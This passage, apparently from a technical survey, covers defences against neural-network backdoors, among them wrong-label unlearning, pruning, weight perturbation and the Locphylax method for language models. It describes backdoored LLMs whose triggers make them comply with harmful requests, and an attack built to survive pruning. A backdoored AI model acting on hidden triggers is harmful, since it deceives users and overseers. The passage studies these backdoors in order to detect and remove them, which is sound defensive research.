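| WaNet | 99.7 | 93.7 | 2.0 |
| Average of all 12 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 5.1 |

Average CA dropped by 0.9 points, from 93.2% to 92.3%. This follows almost directly from the threshold, since rejecting 1% of inputs at random would lower CA by 0.93 points. The drop is less informative than the ASR that came with it. Neural Attention Distillation, which removes backdoors by using a fine-tuned copy to retrain the original, left a similar average ASR of 6.7% but lowered CA by 7.2 points.

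AUROC alone can overstate how well a detector works. Against the Dynamic attack, the detector's AUROC was 99.1%, but one triggered input in six still succeeded at the threshold the defender would use.

BaDExpert also worked well under light poisoning, where reconstructive neuron pruning performed badly. With only 50 poisoned images in the training set, the Blend attack had an ASR of 80.8%, and BaDExpert detected it with an AUROC of 99.2%. However, the two methods have different tasks, since BaDExpert only has to recognise triggered inputs, not remove the backdoor from the network.

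### Fewer clean images

The default of 2,000 clean images is 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set, more than many defences assume. Xie and colleagues repeated the test on BadNets and Blend with smaller sets:

| Clean images | AUROC on BadNets (%) | AUROC on Blend (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| 200 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 72.9 |

On Blend, most of the loss seems to come from M′. M′ alone fell below 90% with fewer than 1,000 clean images, while the expert alone stayed at about 95% with as few as 200. This is probably because the expert only has to forget the normal task, while M′ has to relearn it after being severely disrupted at the start. With 1,000 images, M′ recovered a CA of only about 60%. A defender with 200 images may do better with the expert alone than with the full method.

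The expert can make up for a weak repaired model, but not for one that does far worse than guessing. One test replaced M′ with fine-pruned models, which had lost the neurons that stay dormant on clean images. These models averaged an AUROC of 58.6% alone and 96.3% with the expert. On the Dynamic attack, however, the fine-pruned model scored only 8.3% alone, and adding the expert raised this only to 66.6%.

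### Shifted and random labels

CFT, as one of the four exposure techniques of Li and colleagues, uses random wrong labels. Its objective is

min over θ of the average of L(f(x; θ), y′), with y′ ≠ y

where y′ is a wrong label drawn at random for the clean image x. The BaDExpert expert has the same objective with a fixed rule for y′. Xie and colleagues also tried random labels, as well as "soft" labels that spread equal weight over all the wrong classes. Both alternatives lowered CA and preserved the backdoor, and the resulting detectors were about as good. They settled on shifted labels mainly because it was easier to find stable settings for them.

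How the wrong labels are chosen affects what the model learns. If every cat is labelled a deer, the network can learn that rule and become confidently wrong. If the wrong labels are redrawn at random at every step, there is no rule to learn, and a ten-class model can do no better than give each of the nine wrong classes a probability of 1/9, for a loss of ln 9, or about 2.2. If the labels are random but fixed, a large network can memorise the defence data, and it may then forget less of the normal task than you would expect from its training loss.

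In either case the loss has a floor, unlike in gradient ascent, and the gradients shrink or average out as the model approaches it.

### Why Selective Amnesia loses the backdoor

Selective Amnesia uses nearly the same training to destroy backdoors. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tune the suspect model on random wrong labels, so it forgets both the normal task and the backdoor. They then fine-tune it on correct labels, which restores only the normal task. If wrong labels erase the backdoor, it is hard to see how they could also expose it.

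The two papers used these settings on CIFAR-10:

| Run | Wrong labels | Clean images | Learning rate | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDExpert, default | Shifted by one class | 2,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 epoch (16 steps) | CA down about 50 points, ASR almost unchanged |
| BaDExpert, larger rate | Shifted by one class | 2,000 | 10⁻³ | 1 epoch (16 steps) | CA and ASR both near 0% |
| Selective Amnesia, forgetting step | Random, redrawn each epoch | 50 | Not reported | Usually under 10 epochs (under 20 steps) | Both tasks forgotten |
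| Selective Amnesia, separate test | Random | 1,000 | Not reported | 1 epoch (4 steps) | CA and ASR both near 0% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning rate. In their own experiments, raising it tenfold was enough to erase the backdoor instead of exposing it. Zhu and colleagues do not report a rate, but their settings fit this explanation. Their separate test used half as many images and a quarter as many steps as BaDExpert, yet it wiped out both tasks. More data or longer training cannot explain that, so each step was probably much larger. The networks and triggers also differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

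These made-up class scores show how step size could decide the outcome. Before fine-tuning, a clean picture of a cat scores 6 for "cat" and 2 for "deer". With the trigger added, the same picture scores 12 for the target label "dog" and still 2 for "deer". Training the network to label cats as deer raises the deer score of any picture that looks like a cat, including one with the trigger.

| Rise in the deer score | Clean cat | Triggered cat |
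|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cat (6 against 2) | Dog (12 against 2) |
| 6 | Deer (8 against 6) | Dog (12 against 8) |
| 12 | Deer (14 against 6) | Deer (14 against 12) |

The middle row shows an exposed model, and the last row shows Selective Amnesia before recovery. The training does not change the trigger's own contribution of 12, but the wrong label eventually outweighs it. On this account, the backdoor survives as long as the trigger's lead is larger than the change in the scores. A weak backdoor would leave the defender a narrow range of safe settings.

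Zhu and colleagues give a more formal argument. They approximate the network as a linear model over fixed features and measure forgetting by the change in its outputs on a set of inputs X:

forgetting(X) = ‖ K(X, F) [K(F, F) + λI]⁻¹ r ‖²

Here F is the set of clean images used for forgetting, K measures how similarly the network responds to two sets of inputs, r is the gap between the new labels and the current predictions, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Wrong labels make r as large as possible. Zhu and colleagues conclude that wrong labels cause the most forgetting on any input, with or without a trigger.

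The theory is compatible with exposure. Its result compares different labels for the same images, so it does not imply that the clean and backdoor tasks fade at the same speed, since K(X, F) can be smaller for triggered inputs than for clean ones. The formula also describes a model at the end of its training on the wrong labels, whereas BaDExpert stops after one gentle epoch.

Xie and colleagues found that the backdoor consistently faded more slowly than the normal task, but in the separate test by Zhu and colleagues, which varied the share of wrong labels from 10% to 100%, ASR fell slightly faster than CA. If the order does reverse for some networks or triggers, a lower learning rate will not always preserve the backdoor.

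The defender has to choose the learning rate by watching CA, as with the pruning threshold in RNP. Xie and colleagues suggest a rate low enough that CA falls only to about 40%, whereas clean unlearning stops at 10%. This may be because wrong labels compete with the target label, while gradient ascent can push the model towards predicting the target label for clean images.

Good detection does not prove that the expert kept its backdoor. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, where performance on both tasks had collapsed, BaDExpert's AUROC was still 99.9% on BadNets and 95.2% on Blend. M′ alone reached about 96% on Blend, so it could account for most of the detection performance.

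### Recovery after forgetting

For the recovery step on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 correctly labelled images, a tenth the size of the training set, for at most 100 epochs. They stopped once accuracy reached 97% of its original level. On a ResNet-18 with a reflection backdoor, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, ASR fell from 100% to 2.1% and CA from 93.1% to 92.1%.

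Their method worked well with very little data. Using clean sets equal to about 0.1% of the training data for both steps, they treated thousands of models from the IARPA trojan-detection competition and reached an average fidelity of 88% to 93%, depending on the round. The method was less effective against Adaptive-Blend, an attack designed to give triggered and clean images similar representations inside the network, and left ASR at about 22%.

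Recovery is fast because forgetting mostly changes the layers near the output, so the earlier layers keep many of their features and possibly parts of the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned treated models on 10,000 images, the backdoor returned with an ASR of at least 89% once more than 4% of those images carried the trigger. They describe their method as disabling a backdoor rather than removing it completely.

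### Confusion training on a suspect dataset

A defender who has the training data can use wrong labels to find the poisoned samples. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) propose a method for this in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Their method, confusion training, poisons the dataset a second time with mislabelled clean images that interfere with the normal task.

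The defender first trains a model on the suspect dataset in the usual way, backdoor included. Training then continues on two batches at once, one from the suspect dataset and one of trusted clean images with random wrong labels. The combined loss is

L = [ L_suspect + (λ − 1)·L_confusion ] / λ

where λ is greater than 2, so that the mislabelled images get more weight. With λ = 10, for example, they would account for 90% of the loss. The suspect data keep teaching the model that a cat is a cat, and the mislabelled data overrule them. Nothing in the mislabelled data contradicts the link between the trigger and the target label. At the end, the defender flags every training sample whose given label the model still predicts.

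In confusion training, the poisoned samples in the suspect dataset keep reinforcing the backdoor, so the method does not depend on small weight updates as BaDExpert does. Selective Amnesia trains without such samples, so nothing restores the backdoor during training. However, confusion training needs the poisoned dataset, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it.

Qi and colleagues redraw the wrong labels at every step, because with fixed labels the model could memorise both the suspect and the mislabelled data, and the defender would then flag the entire dataset. They also exclude the true label from the random draw, which pushes the model's accuracy on clean samples below chance and so reduces false alarms. The trusted images do not need labels, since the backdoored model's predictions are accurate enough to identify which label to exclude.

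The defender repeats the process for several rounds, each time discarding the suspect samples with the highest loss. These are mostly clean, so the share of poisoned samples rises. For example, if 150 of 50,000 samples are poisoned, discarding 45,000 clean ones raises the share from 0.3% to 3%, and the next model learns the backdoor more strongly. Finally, the defender uses a statistical test on the model's internal features to identify the likely target classes, and flags samples only in those classes.

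On CIFAR-10, confusion training found at least 96% of the poisoned samples for each of 11 attacks and wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.5% of the clean ones. On traffic signs, it found at least 94% for each of nine attacks and wrongly flagged at most 2.6% of the clean samples. SPECTRE, a strong earlier detector that looks for separate clusters in the network's features, found none of the poisoned samples in four of those nine attacks.

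Even a low false-alarm rate can mean most of the flagged samples are clean. With 150 poisoned samples among 50,000, a 3.5% rate would mean about 1,700 clean ones are flagged. That matters little if the defender discards every flagged sample, but it would matter to an investigator trying to work out the trigger from them. Confusion training also flagged 2.2% of a CIFAR-10 training set that contained no poison, so flagged samples are not evidence of an attack.

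### Planting a known backdoor in a language model

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (conference version, July 2026), adds new backdoors to the suspect model and leaves the normal task alone. The defender has clean training data and access to the weights but does not know the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

In one case, an attacker trained Qwen2.5-7B to begin its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The defender then trained the model to respond to two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", with the harmless sentence "What can I say". Clean examples in the same training run preserved the model's normal answers.

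The training objective is

L_total = L_inj + α·L_cluster

L_inj is the usual loss on the clean examples and on those with either known trigger. L_cluster sums the squared distances from each triggered example's internal representation in the final layer to the centre of its own trigger's group and to the centre of the other group, so lowering it pulls the two groups together. The factor α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude. If they start at 3 and 400, α is 0.01.

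After this training, prompts with the attacker's trigger also moved close to the known groups in the final layer. Lin, Yu and colleagues explain this as answer overwriting, in which the new backdoors are so strong that the attacker's trigger also starts to produce the defender's sentence. Without the clustering loss, the overwriting was only partial.

The second stage trains the model to give correct answers to clean prompts and to prompts with the two known triggers. If the unknown trigger now depends on the same internal behaviour as the known ones, correcting the model's responses to the known triggers should also correct its response to the unknown one, even if the defender never finds it.

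After the defender plants new backdoors, the attacker's original trigger appears to switch to the pathway that the planted triggers use. Lin, Yu and colleagues disabled single attention heads, the components that route information between words, in the layer that mattered most for the backdoor. This reduced the original trigger's success by about 40% on average before the new backdoors were planted, and by about 94% afterwards. The most important layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, the same layer as for the planted triggers.

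The main tests used a sentiment task and triggers that were a word, a phrase or a paragraph long. Fine-Mixing, the strongest baseline on average, blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean pretrained model before fine-tuning.

| Average ASR (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.60 | 94.98 | 99.33 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 41.47 | 90.29 | 89.58 |
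| Fine-Mixing | 18.73 | 27.49 | 9.42 |
| Locphylax | 5.88 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

Accuracy on the task stayed between 94% and 96% for all three models after Locphylax. Clean fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because Locphylax also ends with training on correct answers. This training seems to work much better once the unknown backdoor behaves like one that the defender can trigger.

Locphylax preserves the normal task and does not reveal the attacker's trigger or whether there was one, so it is not backdoor exposure in the strict sense. The evidence is weaker for backdoors that act late in an answer. Lin, Yu and colleagues trained models to begin with a refusal and then give harmful content, and Locphylax reduced ASR to 0% on both models. But they used only 26 prompts, and no successes in 26 attempts is consistent with a true rate of about 10%.

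## Pruning

Unlearning and fine-tuning adjust a network's weights step by step, whereas pruning deletes parts of the network, usually whole neurons, by fixing their outputs at zero. In a convolutional layer, "neuron" here means one output channel.

Defenders prune a network either to remove a backdoor or to expose it. In both cases they run clean images through the network and record each neuron's average activation (the size of its output). In fine-pruning, a removal method from 2018, they cut the least active neurons, hoping that the backdoor depends on them. In exposure pruning, they cut the most active neurons instead, hoping that only the backdoor remains.

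### A network of six neurons

Suppose a network sorts pictures into four equally common classes (cat, deer, horse and dog), and an attacker has planted a backdoor with the target label "dog". The layer before the output has six neurons.

| Neuron | Responds to | Average activation on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat neuron | Cats | 2.0 |
| Deer neuron | Deer | 1.8 |
| Horse neuron | Horses | 1.5 |
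| Dog neuron | Dogs | 1.2 |
| Trigger neuron | The trigger, and very faintly any image | 0.1 |
| Idle neuron | Nothing | 0 |

A strong signal from the trigger neuron outweighs all the others and produces the label "dog".

Fine-pruning starts at the bottom of the table, with the idle neuron, and cutting it changes nothing. Cutting the trigger neuron then lowers ASR from 100% to 0% and leaves CA at 100%. The defender stops there because the next cut would remove the dog neuron and lower CA to 75%.

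Exposure pruning removes the highest-ranked neurons first. Without the cat neuron, a picture of a cat produces only the trigger neuron's faint signal, so the network classifies it as a dog. After the removal of three neurons, the network classifies every picture as a dog, with clean accuracy (CA) at 25% and the attack success rate (ASR) still at 100%.

Suppose the network also has a seventh neuron, the frog neuron, for a fifth class. Its average activation on clean images is 1.9. The attacker has moved the backdoor into this neuron, so the old trigger neuron no longer responds to anything. A moderate activation of the frog neuron makes the network predict "frog", and a very strong one, which only the trigger produces, makes it predict "dog".

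| Network | Neurons cut | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six neurons | Idle, trigger (fine-pruning) | 100 | 0 |
| Six neurons | Cat, deer, horse (exposure) | 25 | 100 |
| Seven neurons | Idle, old trigger (fine-pruning) | 100 | 100 |
| Seven neurons | Cat, frog (exposure) | 60 | 0 |

Both methods fail on the larger network. Fine-pruning cuts two silent neurons, which has no effect, and a third cut would lower CA by 20 points. Exposure pruning cuts the frog neuron second, which deletes the backdoor while most of the normal task still works. A defender who keeps cutting until CA is low will then find no backdoor and may conclude that the original model was clean.

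### Fine-pruning and the attack against it

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested the method on three backdoored networks, pruning only the last convolutional layer of each. The triggers were a pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for spoken digits and a Post-it note for traffic signs. As in the six-neuron example, the first cuts had no effect, later ones weakened the backdoor, and the last ones harmed clean accuracy. ASR dropped sharply once between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons were gone.

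A defender cannot see when ASR drops, so Liu and colleagues stopped pruning once CA had fallen by more than 4%. The full method then fine-tunes the pruned network on clean data.

| Attack | ASR without defence (%) | Pruning only (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | 77 | 13 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 35 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

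The traffic-sign figures are high partly because that attack had no target label, so any misreading of a triggered sign counted as a success.

Fine-tuning alone completely removed the face network's backdoor, although Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning alone leaves backdoor neurons unchanged because clean images give them no gradient. Either some of the network's backdoor neurons were active on clean images, or changes elsewhere in the network overrode them.

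The same paper describes an attack that defeats pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its least active neurons, and trains the backdoor into the smaller network that remains. The attacker then puts the pruned neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay inactive. The defender prunes these neurons first, which leaves the backdoor in place. On the spoken digits, reducing ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Fine-tuning after pruning still worked well on faces and digits, where it reduced ASR to 0%. Clean images now activated the neurons that carried the backdoor, so fine-tuning could change those neurons.

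On the face network with decoys, ASR did not fall until CA was below 23%. Pruning therefore failed to remove the backdoor, but it did produce the low CA and high ASR that exposure aims for. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports a similar pattern for an attack that can send an input to any class the attacker chooses. Pruning quiet neurons lowered CA considerably more than ASR at every pruning rate. Quiet neurons are therefore sometimes the better ones to prune for exposure, but the defender cannot know in advance when this is the case.

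### An uneven record

Xie and colleagues included fine-pruning among the baselines for BaDExpert, their detector based on wrong labels. They used 2,000 clean images and cut inactive neurons from the last convolutional layer until clean accuracy had dropped by 10%. They mention no fine-tuning afterwards, so their results seem to cover only the pruning half of fine-pruning.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Training images poisoned | ASR before (%) | ASR after pruning (%) |
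|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.3% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blend | 0.3% | 91.9 | 88.6 |
| Clean-label (Turner and colleagues) | 0.3% | 99.9 | 87.4 |
| Dynamic | 0.3% | 99.1 | 86.1 |
| Trojan (patch) | 0.3% | 99.9 | 64.2 |
| SIG | 2% | 82.7 | 58.3 |
| ISSBA | 2% | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| WaNet | 5% | 93.7 | 2.6 |
| BPP (altered colour depth) | 20% | 99.8 | 8.3 |
| Three attacks on finished models | Varies | 99.5 to 100.0 | 91.5 to 100.0 |
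| Average of all 12 | | 97.2 | 65.2 |

Clean accuracy (CA) fell by 11.1 points on average, from 93.2% to 82.1%, but this drop mostly reflects the stopping rule rather than the method. The result on BadNets, the simplest attack, is more informative, because pruning lowered accuracy by ten points without providing any protection.

Among the nine attacks that poisoned the original training run, pruning did worst where the attacker had poisoned only 0.3% of the images. The 2018 tests, where pruning did well, used heavy poisoning. Liu and colleagues added 300 triggered recordings to 3,000 clean ones in one test, and a triggered copy of every traffic-sign image in another. Perhaps a network trained on many triggered examples develops separate neurons for the trigger. This is a guess, because the attacks in the table differ in their triggers as well as their poisoning rates. It would fit with the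 finding that reconstructive neuron pruning, which learns its masks, had trouble with lightly poisoned models.

### Cutting the active neurons

The idea that a sparser network can reveal a backdoor goes back at least to *Quarantine* (2022), whose subtitle is "Sparsity Can Uncover the Trojan Attack Trigger for Free". Li and colleagues give a recipe in four steps:

1. Run the clean defence data through the network and rank the neurons by the size of their activations.
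2. Start with a mask of ones and set the entries of the n most active neurons to zero.
3. Repeat this for pruning rates between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1.
4. Accept a model whose ASR is at least 90% and whose CA is close to 30%.

The paper calls this "iterative magnitude pruning" in its algorithm. That term usually refers to ranking weights by size, but the appendix describes a ranking by activation.

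The search is coarse because the defender has only nine candidate rates between 0, which leaves the network unchanged, and 1, which removes everything. In a layer with 512 neurons, each step removes about 51. If the backdoor disappears in the same step that brings CA down to 30%, no candidate will pass.

Pruning came last of the four exposure techniques on Li and colleagues' own score. One likely reason is that deleting a neuron used for both clean and triggered images removes its contribution to both. Gradient ascent can spoil what the neuron does for clean images while keeping, or even strengthening, what it does for triggered ones.

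Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, suggests that some backdoors cannot work without the normal task. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how fine-tuning changes the weights of the adapter between a model's image encoder and its language model. It compares the five main directions of change in a backdoored LLaVA-1.5-7B with those in a cleanly fine-tuned one. For all six attacks, most directions differed by less than 30°, but one differed by more than 70°. Removing that direction reduced the attack success rate to about 0%.

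They then discarded all of the fine-tuning except the odd direction. ASR was low, so the backdoor also needed the directions that served the normal task. This is direct evidence against strong separability, at least for backdoors in adapters. These are directions in weight space, not neurons, but a defender who pruned everything the normal task used would probably disable such a backdoor too.

The same study helps to explain why fine-pruning can leave a backdoor behind. Measured by squared size, at least 93% of the weight change along the odd directions remained after fine-pruning and each of the other three existing defences, compared with at most 17% after Yang and colleagues' own method.

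### Choosing a pruning rate without triggered images

The last step of the recipe requires measuring ASR, but the defender in Li and colleagues' setting has no triggered images to measure it with. Their experiments therefore show that a suitable pruned model often exists among the nine candidates, but not whether a real defender could identify it.

CA alone will not do, as the frog neuron shows. It falls on schedule whether or not the backdoor survives.

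Label consistency might be a better substitute. It is the drift of an exposed model's predictions towards the target label, and the defender can see it with clean images alone. Li and colleagues showed this drift for clean unlearning but not for pruning. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* reports a similar drift when a defender perturbs a backdoored network's neurons.

At a CA of 30%, the drift cannot be complete, since the model still classifies three in ten images correctly. But if every mistake on CIFAR-10 went to the target label, that label would receive up to 80% of predictions: 70% from mistakes and 10% from images that belong to the class. If the mistakes were spread evenly, each label would receive about 10%. The defender could plot the most-predicted label's share at each pruning rate and choose the rate at which it peaks.

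This check has two weaknesses. With an all-to-all backdoor, the predictions need not concentrate on any one label, and a clean network may also favour one class once it has lost most of its neurons. The defender would at least need to prune a trusted network of the same design for comparison.

The defender could also adapt the approach of Locphylax, the language-model defence that plants known backdoors. They would plant a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, prune the copy at each rate, and pick a rate at which the known trigger still works at least 90% of the time. This would help only if the unknown backdoor used neurons with similar levels of activity, and the extra training might alter the unknown backdoor. Pruning can also activate some backdoors, so any pruning-based check has to account for them.

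### Five ways to prune a language model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They expected general ability to be spread widely across a model and a backdoor to be concentrated in a small part of it. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor first.

The experiment covered five pruning strategies: removing whole attention heads, removing whole MLP layers (the blocks that process each word's representation separately), cutting the smallest weights across the whole model, cutting the smallest weights layer by layer, and cutting weights at random. None of these ranks parts of the model by their activity on clean data, so the experiment shows what survives when a defender prunes without that guidance, and doesn't test fine-pruning or the exposure recipe.

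One set of backdoors made models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, and another made their answers wildly negative. Hughes and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25. Sparsity is the share of the targeted parts that they removed.

| Pruning | ASR, refusal backdoor (%) | ASR, sentiment backdoor (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
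| None | About 21 | 46 | 0.58 |
| 50% of attention heads | About 10 | About 26 | About 0.44 |
| 50% of MLP layers | About 7 | About 26 | About 0.44 |
| 50% of weights, whole model | About 2 | Not given | About 0.30 |
| 90% sparsity | Not given | 61 to 81 | 0.24 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor is more concentrated than general ability, which kept about 75% of its original score. But guessing alone would achieve 43% of the original score. Measured above the guessing level, the models kept about 58% of their ability. The refusal backdoor kept about 48% of its ASR after the models lost attention heads and 33% after they lost MLP layers, so the gap remains but is small for attention heads.

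The scoring may account for some of the drop in ASR. An answer counts as a successful attack on refusal only if it carries out the harmful request, and a damaged model may be unable to write such an answer. This is probably why ASR was only about 2% when MMLU was 0.30. The starting ASR of 21% is also an average over many backdoors that never worked well, and some models complied with harmful requests even without the trigger.

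The sentiment backdoor behaved differently. At 50% sparsity, it weakened about as much as general ability did. At 90%, its ASR rose well above the original 46%, while MMLU fell to chance. By these measures, the pruned model resembles an exposed model, which has lost the normal task and shows the attacker's behaviour more strongly than before.

Broken text is a likelier explanation for the rise than an isolated backdoor. Another language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judged whether each answer was strongly negative, and its instructions allowed only "yes" or "no". A model that scores at chance on MMLU after losing 90% of its weights may well produce gibberish, which the judge would still have had to label one way or the other. The dip to 26% before the rise also looks odd if pruning was gradually isolating the backdoor.

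Testing the pruned models on prompts without the trigger would help settle the question. Before pruning, the sentiment models gave strongly negative answers to only 1% to 3% of such prompts, but Hughes and colleagues do not report the rate after pruning. If it stayed near 3%, the trigger would still be causing the negative answers. If it also rose to 61% or more, the result would remain ambiguous, because a fully exposed model should show the attacker's behaviour on every input. Applying the same pruning to the matched clean models that the team trained for each configuration could resolve this. If their answers also seemed negative, the judge would be scoring damage from pruning as negative sentiment.

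### Pruning attention heads

Other studies have looked for the attention heads that a backdoor uses. Lin, Yu and colleagues took a language model whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests and replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time with a uniform one. ASR fell most when the head was in layer 5 or 11, so this backdoor was at least partly localised. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes removing the heads whose attention shifts to the trigger, which helped backdoored sentiment classifiers label triggered text correctly. Both methods can be used only when the trigger is known.

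Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tried to find the right heads without it. Despite the title, they tested BERT, a small model by current standards, on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In their gradient-based method, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data and scores each head by

I = Σ ‖∂L/∂W_key‖

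summed over batches of clean data, where L is the loss and W_key is one of the head's weight matrices. A low score means that small changes to those weights barely affect the clean loss. The defender cuts the lowest-scoring heads until accuracy drops below 85%, restores the most important heads from the last step, removes the rest of the chosen heads from the original suspect model, and fine-tunes it on clean data. The logic is the same as in fine-pruning, with gradients in place of activations.

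Of the other five strategies, one cut heads by their variance in each layer, one added a penalty that favours sparse weights, one cut heads at random and combined several pruned models, one used reinforcement learning to choose the heads, and one (Bayesian pruning) cut the heads with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The outcome measure was the label flip rate, the share of negative sentences containing the trigger that the model classified as positive.

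| Method | Flip rate, syntax trigger (%) | Flip rate, style trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.7 ± 4.0 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning at 2.5 times the learning rate | 33.4 ± 3.9 | 28.2 ± 3.8 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7 ± 0.9 | 30.3 ± 1.4 |
| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 35.5 ± 2.0 | 28.1 ± 1.5 |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.4 ± 1.4 | 29.5 ± 1.3 |

Chapagain and colleagues recommend gradient-based pruning for syntax triggers and reinforcement learning or Bayesian pruning for style triggers. But a defender cannot choose a method by trigger type without knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate also came within 1.6 points of the best pruning method on the syntax trigger and within 0.1 points on the style trigger. Both gaps are well within the variation between runs. Pruning gave steadier results, however, and the reinforcement-learning version kept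 about 1.5 points more clean accuracy on the style attack.

All of these methods had access to 60,570 clean training sentences, far more than the small defence sets used for images, yet the model still misclassified more than a quarter of the triggered negative sentences. The backdoor may not have caused all of these errors, since rewriting a film review in the style of the Bible can make its sentiment harder to recognise.

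## Weight perturbation

Weight perturbation keeps every neuron but changes the network's parameters by a limited amount. The defender can search for the change that most harms performance on clean data, add random noise, or multiply chosen parameters by a constant. The search tends to activate a dormant backdoor, which makes the network more likely to assign the target label to clean images. Random noise has mostly been used for a different purpose, to uncover hidden abilities in language models. Multiplying by a constant helps the defender judge whether a single input contains a trigger.

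### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) solves

max over δ of the average of L(f(x; (1 + δ) ⊙ θ), y), with each entry of δ between −ε and ε

where x is a clean image, y its correct label, θ the weights, δ the relative change in each weight and ε the limit on that change. At ε = 0.4, every weight stays between 60% and 140% of its original value. Clean unlearning also raises the loss on clean images, but it puts no limit on how far a weight can move.

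Li and colleagues took the idea from adversarial training, where such perturbations help a network resist manipulated inputs. Their printed formula has the same faulty |L − γ| term as their formula for clean unlearning, but their recipe simply raises the loss:

1. Pick random starting values of δ, within the limits, for the parameters of each BatchNorm layer.
2. Compute the loss on a batch of 128 clean images and move δ uphill, with a learning rate of 0.2.
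3. Move any value that has crossed a limit back to that limit. This "projection" gives the procedure its name, projected gradient descent, although here it climbs.
4. Stop after one pass through the 500 clean images, which takes four steps.

A BatchNorm layer normalises the values in each channel, multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If a normalised value is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the shift is 0.1, the output is 1.1. A defender who can change the scale and shift by up to 40% each can move the output to any value from 0.66 to 1.54, whereas pruning would set it to 0.

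Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, point out that if a defender multiplies a neuron's convolution weights and bias by the same factor, the normalisation that follows cancels the change. Perturbing the BatchNorm scale and shift instead avoids this problem and makes the search much smaller. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 neurons, each with one scale and one shift, compared with 11 million weights. In networks without BatchNorm, including most language models, a defender has to perturb different parameters.

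Li and colleagues report that large perturbations lowered CA while ASR stayed at 90% or more, and that AWP came second to clean unlearning on their own exposure score. They add that the perturbation has to be "well-balanced" because it can also interfere with backdoor features. The recipe does not specify ε, so the defender has the same difficulty choosing it as choosing a pruning rate.

### Why a sensitive backdoor survives

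Wu and Wang found that the neurons most sensitive to adversarial perturbation are strongly related to the backdoor. This seems to conflict with AWP, which relies on the backdoor surviving the perturbation, because you might expect such sensitive neurons to fail first.

The conflict disappears once you separate clean inputs from triggered ones. Take a backdoor neuron with the output

h = max(0, (1 + δ)s + (1 + ξ)b)

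where s is the weighted sum of its inputs, b is its bias, and δ and ξ are the relative changes to the weights and the bias. Suppose s is 0.6 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and b is −0.5. A stronger signal from this neuron pushes an image towards the target label, which raises the loss on clean images from other classes. The search therefore turns the neuron up, with δ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.4.

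| Neuron | Output on clean images | Output on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Before perturbation | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| After perturbation | 0.54 | 6.7 |

The output on clean images rises more than fivefold, so the neuron is highly sensitive. The output on triggered images also rises, so the trigger still works. "Sensitive" here means that the neuron is easy to switch on, which does not make the backdoor easy to destroy.

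Wu and Wang perturbed three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with a Dynamic backdoor. At every perturbation limit they tried, the backdoored networks made more errors on clean images than the clean network did. The backdoored networks misclassified most of these images as the target label, class 0, while the clean network most often mistook images for class 3.

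The drift could also have come from class imbalance, because BadNets had relabelled 5% of the images from other classes, leaving 7,250 images in the target class and 4,750 in each of the others. To test this, Wu and Wang trained another clean network on a set with the same imbalance but no triggers. Its error rate was about the same as the first clean network's, and it assigned far fewer images to class 0 than the BadNets network did. A SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, also produced the drift.

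This drift is the label consistency that Li and colleagues showed for clean unlearning. They did not show it for AWP, but AWP is nearly identical to Wu and Wang's procedure, so it is reasonable to expect the drift there too, at least for all-to-one backdoors.

### Adversarial neuron pruning

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses this sensitivity to remove backdoors. Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights, and solve

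min over m of [ α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and δ and ξ again lie between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate on clean images, and the second penalises masks that leave the network easy to disrupt. The factor α balances the two terms. Wu and Wang used α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4.

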